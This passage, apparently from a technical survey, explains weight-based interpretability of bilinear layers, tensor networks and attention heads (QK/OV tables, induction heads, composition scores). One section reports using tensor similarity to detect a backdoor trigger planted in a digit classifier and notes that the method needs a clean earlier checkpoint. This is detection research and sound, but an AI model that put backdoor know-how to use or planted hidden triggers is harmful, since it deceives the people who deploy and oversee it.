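| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The two usual measures of SAE quality barely changed, while the mean correlation more than tripled. In the less-trained SAEs, the features split into a group that two eigenvectors approximated well and a group they approximated badly. The second group shrank with more training.

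The layer's weights were identical in all five cases, but its interactions looked complicated with the SAE from the shortest training run, and many of them looked simple with SAEs trained for longer. The hopeful interpretation is that longer training brings the SAE's directions closer to the ones the layer uses. If so, the eigenvectors could be used to test aspects of SAE quality that the usual measures miss. Even so, whether a layer looks simple depends on the feature dictionary as well as the weights, and the dictionary is learned from data. If the SAE's training text lacked some kind of input, the table of interactions might have no entry for it, although the layer's weights would still act on it.

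### The explosion of terms

These language results all concern single layers. Each further bilinear layer multiplies pairs of outputs from the layer below, which doubles the degree, so L layers give products of 2^L inputs. Adding a constant to the input allows shorter products as well. Dooms and colleagues include the constant because real problems often depend on low-degree terms.

The number of possible terms grows much faster than the degree. The table lists this number for a network with 256 inputs and 256 units in every layer, along with the approximate number of weights in the bilinear layers.

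| Layers | Highest degree | Possible terms for each output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 | 131,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 186 million | 262,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 526 trillion | 393,000 |
| 4 | 16 | about 3 × 10²⁵ | 524,000 |

If an explanation of a bilinear layer is a list of interactions, the same kind of explanation for a deep network is far too long for a person to read or a computer to store. This is a serious objection to the whole programme. It came up when *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) proposed replacing every part of a transformer with a polynomial equivalent. A reader recalled that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had run similar experiments in 2022. As Riggs understands it, Redwood tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders, and the number of terms grew exponentially. Riggs accepts that the same approach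 would also fail on bilinear transformers.

Nobody has to write the terms out. The trillions of coefficients all come from a few hundred thousand weights, so the last column of the table grows only in proportion to the number of layers. A computer can use those weights to answer many questions about the full set of coefficients, working one layer at a time.

Suppose we want to compare two of these three-layer networks by multiplying the matching entries of their full tensors and adding up the results. Each output has about 10¹⁹ entries, so doing this directly is hopeless. Instead, we start with a table G that contains this sum for every pair of first-layer outputs, one from each network. A unit in the second layer multiplies two weighted sums of first-layer outputs. If its weights are l and r, and those of a unit in the other network are l′ and r′, the sum for these two units is

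½[(lᵀGl′)(rᵀGr′) + (lᵀGr′)(rᵀGl′)].

Every term in this expression comes from the table or the second layer's weights. Computing it for all pairs of units gives the second layer's table, which we can use in the same way for the third layer. Each table has 256 by 256 entries, however deep the network is.

This shows that the number of terms needn't prevent exact calculations about a deep network. The calculation is less useful for understanding the network, because it gives a total over an enormous number of interactions without showing which ones matter or what they mean.

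### Ranking the directions inside a deep network

Dooms and colleagues calculated layer by layer which directions inside a network matter most to its final output. They call their stacked bilinear networks χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable networks". Their algorithm, ODT, is named after its three stages of orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

Orthogonalisation starts at the input and works upwards. The algorithm reshapes a layer's tensor into a wide matrix with one row for each output, then decomposes it into the product of a small square matrix and a wide matrix with orthonormal rows. The wide matrix becomes the new layer, and the square matrix is multiplied into the layer above, once for each of that layer's two factors. The network still computes the same function, but all the differences in scale have moved upwards, so the importance of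 a direction inside the network now depends only on the layers above it.

Diagonalisation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each level, it calculates a matrix that measures how strongly the layers above respond to each direction, then finds the matrix's eigenvectors. These become the level's new dimensions, sorted by eigenvalue, which ranks them by importance to the output. The procedure resembles principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a dataset, but it ranks directions using the weights of the other layers and requires no data.

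Truncation removes the least important dimensions. Dooms and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, measured over all the coefficients of the full tensor, but they don't yet have a bound on how much the network's loss would change. The error and the change in loss could differ considerably, since the coefficients don't reflect which images are common.

In the three-layer SVHN network, most of the complexity visible in a single layer had little effect on the output. Ordinary singular value decomposition, applied to each layer separately, gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229 at the four levels inside the network. ODT, which also accounts for the layers above, gave 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7. An effective dimension below 2 would mean that the network used only the constant and was therefore linear, and the lower levels came close to that.

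Removing 90% of the dimensions caused only a small drop in accuracy. As more were removed, the loss improved and then rose sharply. Dooms and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the network has a core that generalises well and a long tail of accidental correlations. In their account, removing some of the tail might upset the balance, while removing all of it helps.

A short list of top features could still fail to explain an individual prediction. In one example, a 3 looked almost like a 9, and the network's strongest features were evidence for 9. The network answered correctly because many weaker negative features reduced the score for 9.

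ODT takes time proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width. Its memory use grows with the third power of the width, and Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main bottleneck. Going from 256 dimensions to the 4,096 of a medium-sized language model would multiply the time per layer by about 65,000 and the memory by about 4,000. Dooms and colleagues also warn that deeper models may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

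### Attention without softmax

A transformer with bilinear MLP layers still isn't a polynomial, because softmax divides every position's weight by a sum over all positions. Riggs describes two replacements for softmax. The simpler one squares each attention score. The other, bilinear attention, is slightly more expressive. It gives each head two sets of query and key matrices and multiplies the two scores. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used bilinear attention in a small language model.

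Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the stream at an earlier one. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two QK matrices, each the product of a set of query and key weights, and let M be the product of the output and value weights. The head's output at position i is

Σⱼ (xᵢᵀS₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀS₂xⱼ)Mxⱼ,

where j runs over position i and all earlier ones. Each score contains xᵢ once and xⱼ once, which makes four factors for the two scores. The value Mxⱼ contributes a fifth, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5.

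The two usual additions to attention preserve this form because they depend only on the tokens' positions. The causal mask stops a position from attending to later ones, and rotary embeddings encode distance by rotating queries and keys. Without softmax, the weight that one position receives doesn't depend on the others, and the weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

This removes the gap between what a head's matrices determine and how much attention a position gets, but it makes the interactions more complicated. Each term of a bilinear MLP layer combines two feature activations, while each term of a bilinear attention head combines five, two at the current position and three at the other. The polynomial degree also grows faster with depth. A block with one bilinear attention layer and one bilinear MLP layer has degree 10, and six such blocks reach degree one million.

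Normalisation is the remaining obstacle. Transformers often use RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream at each position by the root mean square of its entries before a layer reads it. Some models also divide each query and key by its own length. Neither operation is a polynomial, because each divides by a square root that depends on the activations. Riggs says that RMSNorm can still be treated as part of a tensor network, a large tensor built from smaller connected ones, but that query-key normalisation cannot. Riggs's models use both, so a small part of them falls outside the theory.

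RMSNorm does limited harm to the analysis of a single bilinear layer. If B(x) is the output of a layer without biases, then B(cx) = c²B(x) for any number c, so dividing the input by its length scales all the interactions by the same factor. Riggs regards this as a general advantage of tensor networks, since a change of scale would leave every circuit in the model unchanged. That holds for a simple stack of such layers, but not when a residual stream carries the input past the layer. Scaling x by c in x + B(x) gives cx + c²B(x), which changes the relative size of the two terms.

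The same algebra helps with steering, a technique in which researchers add a vector s to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For a bilinear layer,

B(x + s) = B(x) + 2B(x, s) + B(s),

where B(x, s) stands for the interactions between x and s. The weights alone give B(s), and they also give a fixed matrix that turns any x into B(x, s). With a ReLU layer, by contrast, the added vector could turn units on or off in ways that depend on the input. Riggs notes the limit of the bilinear case, which is that nobody can calculate how s interacts with the text until they have the text.

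Researchers can also avoid the problem when they design the model. Dooms and colleagues normalised their χ-net with an average, which they multiplied into the weights after training, so the resulting network is an exact polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used no normalisation between the layers of their language model. They divided the final vectors by one number for the whole sequence, which doesn't change how the model ranks possible next tokens.

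### Comparing networks by their tensors

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put the layer-by-layer calculation to use in tensor similarity, the weight-based score that they tested on a backdoored classifier. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by dividing their dot product by their lengths. Tensor similarity does the same for two networks A and B, using the full tensors:

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

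How ⟨A, B⟩ weighs different entries is a matter of choice. They chose it to equal the average dot product of the two networks' outputs on random inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed. For two single outputs with symmetric interaction matrices P and Q, that average has a simple formula:

E[(xᵀPx)(xᵀQx)] = 2 tr(PQ) + tr(P) tr(Q),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right-hand side contains only weights, so it gives the average over infinitely many random inputs without running the network on any of them.

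For deep networks the score is an approximation, though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as very tight. They symmetrise each layer separately because full symmetrisation, which would rearrange inputs across the whole tensor, takes too much computation. As a result, two networks that compute the same function can get a low score. For example, suppose one two-layer network multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, and another multiplies x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but they share no first-layer product, so the recursion starts with a table of zeros and gives a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still means that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. Misleadingly low scores are probably a minor problem for successive versions of one network, whose layers change gradually, but could matter more for networks trained separately.

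Real inputs aren't random noise, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also checked the tensor similarity score against outputs on nine kinds of input. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of the nine kinds, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the outputs. For the other, the correlation was 0.61. The fourth number in those inputs was always −10 and so was almost never the answer, and many of the weights therefore had no effect on the result but still counted in the score. Language models may well have many such weights, since most sequences of tokens never occur in real text.

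In the backdoor test, the classifier labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9s, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. Δ measures how clearly checkpoints (saved versions of the network) from before and after the backdoor was introduced differ. It is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods, so a larger Δ means a clearer break.

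| What was compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did better than the two other methods that don't require knowing about the attack, though its lead over a plain comparison of the weight matrices was modest. The 0.43 for the digit 9 is more impressive, but choosing that slice in advance requires knowing the target. In their summary, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that this would be cheating, and suggest that a search for the responsible parameters would lead mostly to 9, with some effect on 4. The method also needs an earlier, clean version of the network for comparison, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a network that someone downloaded without one.

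Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the slices more convincingly in another experiment. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. After they removed 9, its slice resembled the one from before the network had learned 9 and had almost nothing in common with the slices from the stages that included it. They also calculated the difference between a second network's tensors before and after it learned 9, having trained that network from a different random start. The first network's similarity to that difference fell when it forgot 9 and recovered when it learned 9 again. This suggests a change found in one network can help researchers look for the same change in another.

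In a third test, a single bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113. Networks often memorise the training examples in this task long before their accuracy on new ones suddenly rises. The score showed that the network was still reorganising after that rise, as it settled on the frequencies it used for the calculation.

The only language model in these tests had two bilinear attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from its training. Ordinary comparisons separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, whereas tensor similarity divided training into periods with sharp transitions between them. The researchers didn't investigate what the model had learned in each period, so it is hard to tell whether the transitions were important or mostly changed how the model responds to inputs that never occur.

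A reader raised this concern about language models in general, because differences on random strings could dominate the score. One reply was that sensitivity to random strings is an advantage, which is reasonable for finding backdoors. Another was that researchers could replace the random inputs with statistics from a dataset they care about. The score would then be more relevant to real text, but it would no longer be independent of data.

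Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate that tensor similarity detects changes more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible. Tensor similarity can show that two networks differ, and for which outputs, but not what the difference is.

### From calculation to explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) is a more theoretical proposal about the gap between calculating something about a network and understanding it. It argues that an explanation should divide a model into parts that people can describe separately, and that these descriptions should combine, following the connections between the parts, into an account of the whole. The explanation should also be faithful, meaning that someone could rebuild what each part does from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. Matching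 the model's final output isn't enough, since a different mechanism could produce the same answers.

Many explanations could meet these conditions, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They measure length as the total number of bits needed to describe the connections, describe the parts, and relate the parts to human concepts. Their example is a small linear model that identifies animals and their colours. Describing it as one dense matrix takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three parts reduces this to 1,824, although the part for colour still receives information from the part that mainly serves animals. Removing that unnecessary connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the two tasks. The exact figures depend on an arbitrary code, but their order illustrates the idea.

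A deep bilinear network can be written out as a list of products, each extremely simple, but there are far too many of them. Gauderis and colleagues point out that nobody can combine the interactions in an exponentially large diagram, even if every piece is clear. Describing the network as a stack of layers leaves only a few parts, but each is too complicated to explain. A useful explanation needs fewer parts than the list of products and simpler parts than the layers.

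Gauderis and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect that such a decomposition exists. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from a manageable number of smaller functions, each with only a few inputs. However, this doesn't guarantee that a trained network is organised that way, or that researchers could find the right pieces in its weights. Gauderis and colleagues only conjecture that people would understand the pieces, and they haven't yet applied the framework to a trained network. They suggest tensor networks as a promising way to automate the search, because both faithfulness and length might be efficient to calculate in them.

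The results so far suggest that finding such pieces will be difficult. ODT reduces the number of dimensions in each layer, but it doesn't ensure that each dimension depends on only a few in the layer below. The lower layers of the SVHN network did have sparse connections, but according to a reply in the discussion of tensor similarity, connections between layers generally remain dense, which makes later features hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the dimensions to reduce the number of connections helps somewhat, but they must stay at right angles to each other, which limits how simple the result can be, much as it does for the eigenvectors of a single layer.

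Little of this work studies language models. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* identifies only a handful of very recent works that directly analyse the multiplicative structure of language models. None of the experiments described here uses the weights of a bilinear language model to read a circuit that spans several layers. The negation circuit lies within one MLP layer, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues list comparing individual paths through a deep bilinear transformer as a next step. They hope to go beyond induction heads, a mechanism in which two attention layers together continue a repeated sequence. Researchers first found induction heads in ordinary softmax-attention transformers by multiplying the heads' matrices together.

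## Attention heads read from their query-key and output-value matrices

Attention scores are already products of queries and keys, so researchers can get a table of interactions without replacing any layers. This let them find induction heads in ordinary models.

### The table behind an attention score

Write Q, K, V and O for a head's query, key, value and output matrices. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current position and xⱼ the stream at that position or an earlier one, the attention score is

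(Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ = xᵢᵀSxⱼ.

The matrix S = QᵀK is the QK matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, we can calculate the attention pattern from S without computing queries or keys. Many different choices of Q and K give the same S, so the individual numbers in a query vector have no fixed meaning.

S looks like the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, but its two inputs come from different positions, so we can't replace it with its symmetric part. "Bad" at the current position paired with "not" at an earlier one is a different interaction from the reverse.

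The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while each query and key has only 64. S is a 768 × 768 matrix, but Sxⱼ equals Qᵀ(Kxⱼ), and Kxⱼ is a list of 64 numbers. Sxⱼ is therefore always a weighted sum of the 64 columns of Qᵀ, so the rank of S is at most 64. It follows from the weights alone that, for any input, at least 704 independent directions in the stream have no effect on the head's keys, and at least 704 have no effect on its queries.

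In the table of feature interactions, the entry for feature f at the current position and feature g at the other position is fᵀSg. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of table to study small trained heads. Suppose the query side is 2f₁ + f₂, the key side is g₁ + 3g₂, and the table is as follows.

| | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.5 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

The pair f₁ and g₁ contributes 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3, and the pair f₂ and g₂ contributes 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The score is 4.5.

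### What softmax ignores

A score of 4.5 says nothing by itself about how much attention the position gets. Softmax gives position j the share

exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ is its score and the sum runs over all the available positions. Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(c), which cancels. Only the differences between scores matter.

Suppose there is one other position, with the key side g₁ + g₂. Its score is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the first position gets 73% of the attention and the second gets 27%. The pair f₁ and g₁ has the largest weight in the table and contributes most of both scores. But it adds 3 to each, so removing it would leave scores of 1.5 and 0.5 and the same attention shares. The smaller weight therefore determines where the head attends. If only one position had contained g₁, the larger weight would have mattered most.

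For the same reason, adding any constant to a whole row of the token table doesn't change the model, since a row holds one current token's scores with every possible earlier token. Elhage and colleagues note that QK weights for different queries aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. A list of the largest entries in a QK table therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

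### What a head copies

If Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the head's output at i is

Σⱼ AᵢⱼMxⱼ, where M = OV.

M is the OV matrix. It also has rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small, because everything it moves passes through a 64-dimensional value vector. If the attention shares are held fixed, the output is a linear function of the streams. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that we run the model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns frozen. In a transformer without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

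In a model with a single attention layer, both matrices can be written in terms of tokens. E is the embedding matrix, and U is the final matrix that produces the logits. EᵀSE lists the score for every pair of tokens, and UME lists how much attending to each token changes the logit of every next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of these two matrices has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for ways to summarise them.

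Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector of UME with a positive eigenvalue represents a weighted combination of tokens, and attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. One eigenvector might contrast plural words with singular ones, so that attending to plurals makes other plurals more likely. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for many heads, the eigenvalues of UME were mostly positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables directly.

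Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, but they don't prove it for every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 3 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to token 1 makes token 1 less likely. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

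### Skip-trigrams

Together, a head's two tables connect an earlier token, the current one, and a possible next one. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. For example, in "keep … in mind", one head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Another head completes words that the tokeniser has split, attending from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicting "alph".

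The tables also predict mistakes. The QK table pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", while the OV table pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Because no entry depends on all three tokens, a head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights, though other heads may correct some of them.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes one-layer attention-only transformers as an ensemble of skip-trigrams and bigrams (pairs of a current and next token). According to the paper, both tables can be read directly from the weights without running the model, and understanding the model this way is like understanding a giant linear regression. The description doesn't exactly capture what such models can compute, because a sum of skip-trigrams can't reproduce how tokens compete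 for attention in the softmax.

For example, suppose the first token is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always a question mark. The next token should be "yes" after AC or BD, and "no" after AD or BC. Let a, b, c and d be how much each letter raises the score of "yes" relative to "no", and let k be the same quantity for the question mark. A set of skip-trigrams would need a + c + k and b + d + k to be positive, so their sum, a + b + c + d + 2k, would be positive. It would also need a + d + k and b + c + k to be negative, but these have the same sum, so no set of skip-trigrams can implement this rule.

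Two attention heads can solve the task. The first has these scores and effects when it attends from the question mark.

| Token | Score | Effect if the head attends to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | None |
| B | 100 | None |
| C | 0 | Promotes "yes" |
| D | 0 | Promotes "no" |
| Question mark | −100 | None |

If B is present, it takes almost all the attention and the first head does nothing. If the first letter is A, the head attends to C or D and gives the right answer. In the second head, A takes the attention instead, and the effects of C and D are reversed. B's row in the OV table looks unimportant because B never changes the first head's output directly. But B stops C and D from affecting that output by taking attention away from them, which we can see only by comparing attention scores.

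Skip-trigrams can be treated as competing for attention, with the QK table giving their strengths. The attention pattern can then be calculated exactly from the tokens in a text, even if the text is unlike any in the training data. Unlike a coefficient in a linear regression, an entry in the table has an effect that depends on the other tokens in the text. Judging which entries matter in practice therefore requires knowing which tokens tend to occur together.

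Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, measured how well skip-trigram rules work in GPT-2 small, using SAE features instead of individual tokens. They trained an SAE on each head's output and tried to predict when the SAE's features would be active. A rule predicts that an output feature is active when one particular feature is present at the current position and another at an earlier one, provided that the head's weights connect them. For example, one first-layer feature was active on "then" when "If" appeared earlier in the text. About 100 rules gave a good description of most features, though the fit was generally worse in higher layers.

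The test was fairly easy, since it compared the 100 texts that most strongly activated each feature with 100 on which it was inactive, and left out weak activations. Even so, more than a quarter of the features in the first layer had a distractor, another feature that draws attention away and suppresses the output. One output feature responded to the end of web addresses, from "://" to "com", but the word "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed it. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of distractor words to the start of a text, the output fell further with each copy. They also found features that depended on how often a word appeared. Someone who looks only at texts where a feature is active would easily miss distractors, but could find them by comparing entries in the weights.

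### How heads combine

In a model with two or more layers, a head can use what heads in earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Suppose head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. In query composition, head 1's output becomes part of head 2's query, and in key composition it becomes part of head 2's keys. Both change where head 2 attends. In value composition, head 1's output becomes part of head 2's values, so head 2 passes on information that head 1 has already moved.

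Value composition between two heads creates what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is M₂M₁. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so virtual heads far outnumber real ones even without counting chains of three or more.

To estimate which pairs communicate, Elhage and colleagues multiply the relevant matrices and measure the size of the result:

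- Query composition: ‖S₂ᵀM₁‖ / (‖S₂‖‖M₁‖)
- Key composition: ‖S₂M₁‖ / (‖S₂‖‖M₁‖)
- Value composition: ‖M₂M₁‖ / (‖M₂‖‖M₁‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if head 2 reads nothing from the directions head 1 can write to, but unrelated heads score above zero because random directions overlap a little. In a stream with 768 dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the score expected for random matrices of the same shape.

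"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported that one two-layer model had significant composition between only one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. These composition scores were wrong because a software bug had rearranged the matrices, which preserved their eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm used in the scores. The corrected scores showed more composition, including two second-layer heads that also read from a first-layer head attending to the last several tokens. The composition first reported was still present, and it explains how induction heads work.

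### The induction head, step by step

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokeniser splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "D" appears again, the model should predict "urs" next.

1. At the first "urs", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, "D", and adds information about it to the stream. The stream at "urs" now contains both its own identity and the fact that it follows "D".
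2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its keys partly from what the first head wrote. Its key for the first "urs" therefore represents "D". This is the key composition.
3. At the second "D", the induction head's query also represents "D". The query matches the key at the first "urs", so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

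A one-layer model can't form an induction head. It can attend to an earlier "D", but its keys can't represent which token came before. If an induction head finds no match, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

The explanation predicts that the OV matrix copies tokens, and that the QK matrix combined with the first head's OV matrix gives high scores when two tokens are the same. Both token-by-token tables should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this test was circular, since they had noticed these heads because of their high composition scores. It wasn't, because a composition score measures the size of a connection, not its sign.

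They also tested the heads on random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. This is one of the best examples of weights explaining behaviour on text unlike the training data, though it comes from a two-layer model with no MLP layers.

### Searching for channels between heads

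Composition scores work less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) calculated them for GPT-2 small and found that pairs of heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. A head can write many kinds of information, and a later head may use only a small part of it, so the score for the whole matrix can fail to reveal an important connection.

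Their solution was singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components. For a QK matrix,

xᵢᵀSxⱼ = Σₖ σₖ(xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ),

where the directions uₖ are at right angles to one another, as are the vₖ, and the singular values σₖ give the size of each component. Each query direction interacts with just one key direction. The table in the earlier example already has this form, provided that its features are orthogonal and of length 1. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 components, and an OV matrix splits up in the same way.

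Merullo and colleagues tested the method on a well-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier experiments had shown that duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads use this to turn attention away from it, and a mover head copies the remaining name. Merullo and colleagues calculated a separate composition score for each component of the inhibition heads' OV matrices, and individual components stood out. In head 6 of layer 8, one component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. A duplicate-token head communicated with the inhibition heads through two components. Key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head showed no such outlier, even though researchers understand this connection best.

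To check that the components mattered, the researchers removed each one in turn and measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the correct name than to the other. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although it had little effect in one of the four inhibition heads. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with different multiples of its main component. This component represents position in the sentence, because a large multiple in one direction turned attention away from the first name and a large multiple in the other direction turned it away from the second, whatever the names were.

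The same components affect how GPT-2 small handles lists. The model read a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition components to suitable values raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Merullo and colleagues chose the values according to the position of the right answer, so the result shows that the components control the model's choice, but it doesn't provide a practical way to correct the model's errors.

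They could pick out much of the circuit from the weights alone, starting from one known inhibition component. They also searched for other components connected to the mover head and found a strong one in head 3 of layer 8. They had to run the model to learn what this head did, because the weights showed only the connection. The head seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next, such as "pork" after "eat" but not after "drink", but its effect on the mover head was inconsistent.

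### From fixed components to particular inputs

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used singular value decomposition to calculate how much each of a head's 64 components contributed to its attention score for each pair of tokens. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the same name task. They treated the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less as noise. This usually left 20 or fewer components, and often two or three.

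They then traced which earlier heads had written along those directions. When they kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads they found belonged to the known circuit, and these made up 69% of the circuit. Removing the traced signals usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening them made it better, even though each change barely altered the residual stream (cosine similarity generally above 0.999).

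The number of components a head used depended on its job. A previous-token head mainly used one, while a duplicate-token head used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens. When a head wasn't attending strongly to any token, it used a completely different set. Franco and Crovella stress that the relevant components depend on the input, so the analysis needs both the weights, which provide 64 candidates, and the activations, which show which ones are in use.

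The low counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so a few of the largest could add up to the whole score even if the components were chosen at random. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that contributions became more concentrated during training in Pythia-160M, a small language model with saved checkpoints. As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. This effect then disappeared, so it depends on the particular directions that the model learned.

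They also corrected for competition between keys by subtracting the average score of the other positions from each score, which removes anything that every key shares. After this correction, one to four components were typically enough to account for a head's preference on the name task. The largest contributions often came from components with the smallest singular values, so a researcher who kept only the largest components of a QK matrix, as one might with a bilinear layer, could discard the ones that determine where the head attends.

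Singular vectors must be orthogonal, so it isn't obvious why they should correspond to features. The same requirement prevents the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer from matching features in general. Franco and colleagues studied this in a toy model that learned its features and attention weights together. They rewarded the head for attending when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's main pair of singular vectors matched the two features, which had also become orthogonal to the other features. With 100 features and 20 rewarded pairs in a 50-dimensional space, all 20 pairs matched.

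They proved that with one rewarded pair, the singular vectors are the two features, adjusted for how the features overlap with others. The adjustment vanishes when features are spread evenly in all directions. For features as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy model stayed above 0.75. But the toy model had one head, while in a real model many heads share the residual stream and may require different features to be orthogonal. Franco and colleagues didn't examine features directly in real models, and they leave open what generally happens when a head requires more features than it has dimensions.

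Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) included softmax itself in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, which brought the analysis closer to the model's behaviour. They split each earlier component's output along the head's singular vectors and estimated how much each piece affected the attention share. They then removed the most important pieces until the share fell below a threshold. On the name task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 154 connections, compared with 639 under an earlier method that used a linear stand-in for softmax. In Gemma-2 2B, it had 215, compared with 7,086. Many connections in the earlier circuits had apparently contributed to scores without being needed for the attention they were meant to explain.

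A language model described each signal, and a description passed if it fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. Descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is easy to pass, and the lower rate in the largest of the three models is discouraging.

Another possibility is that single heads are the wrong units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces. Unlike singular vectors, the pieces needn't be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. The method finds them by training on text, and it favours pieces that the model can do without on most inputs. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One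 query piece responded to certain forms of "to be", and together with a key piece it detected "it" followed by such a verb. Analysing one head at a time would split this kind of interaction into fragments. However, because the method needs data to find the pieces, its table of interactions no longer comes from the weights alone.

### Normalisation and position

Two common parts of a transformer make the QK table harder to use. The first is layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each attention layer. It subtracts the average of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. If we ignore biases, the score becomes

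xᵢᵀSxⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ),

where σᵢ and σⱼ are now the standard deviations at the two positions.

Dividing by σᵢ scales every key's score equally, so it changes how sharply the head attends but not which position gets the most attention. If σᵢ is 2, the scores of 4.5 and 3.5 become 2.25 and 1.75, and the attention shares change from 73% and 27% to 62% and 38%. Dividing by σⱼ can change the ranking, because σⱼ can differ between keys. If σⱼ is 1.5 for the first key and 1 for the second, the scores become 3 and 3.5. Since σⱼ depends on everything in the stream at that position, even a feature with no entry in the table can reduce the attention the position gets.

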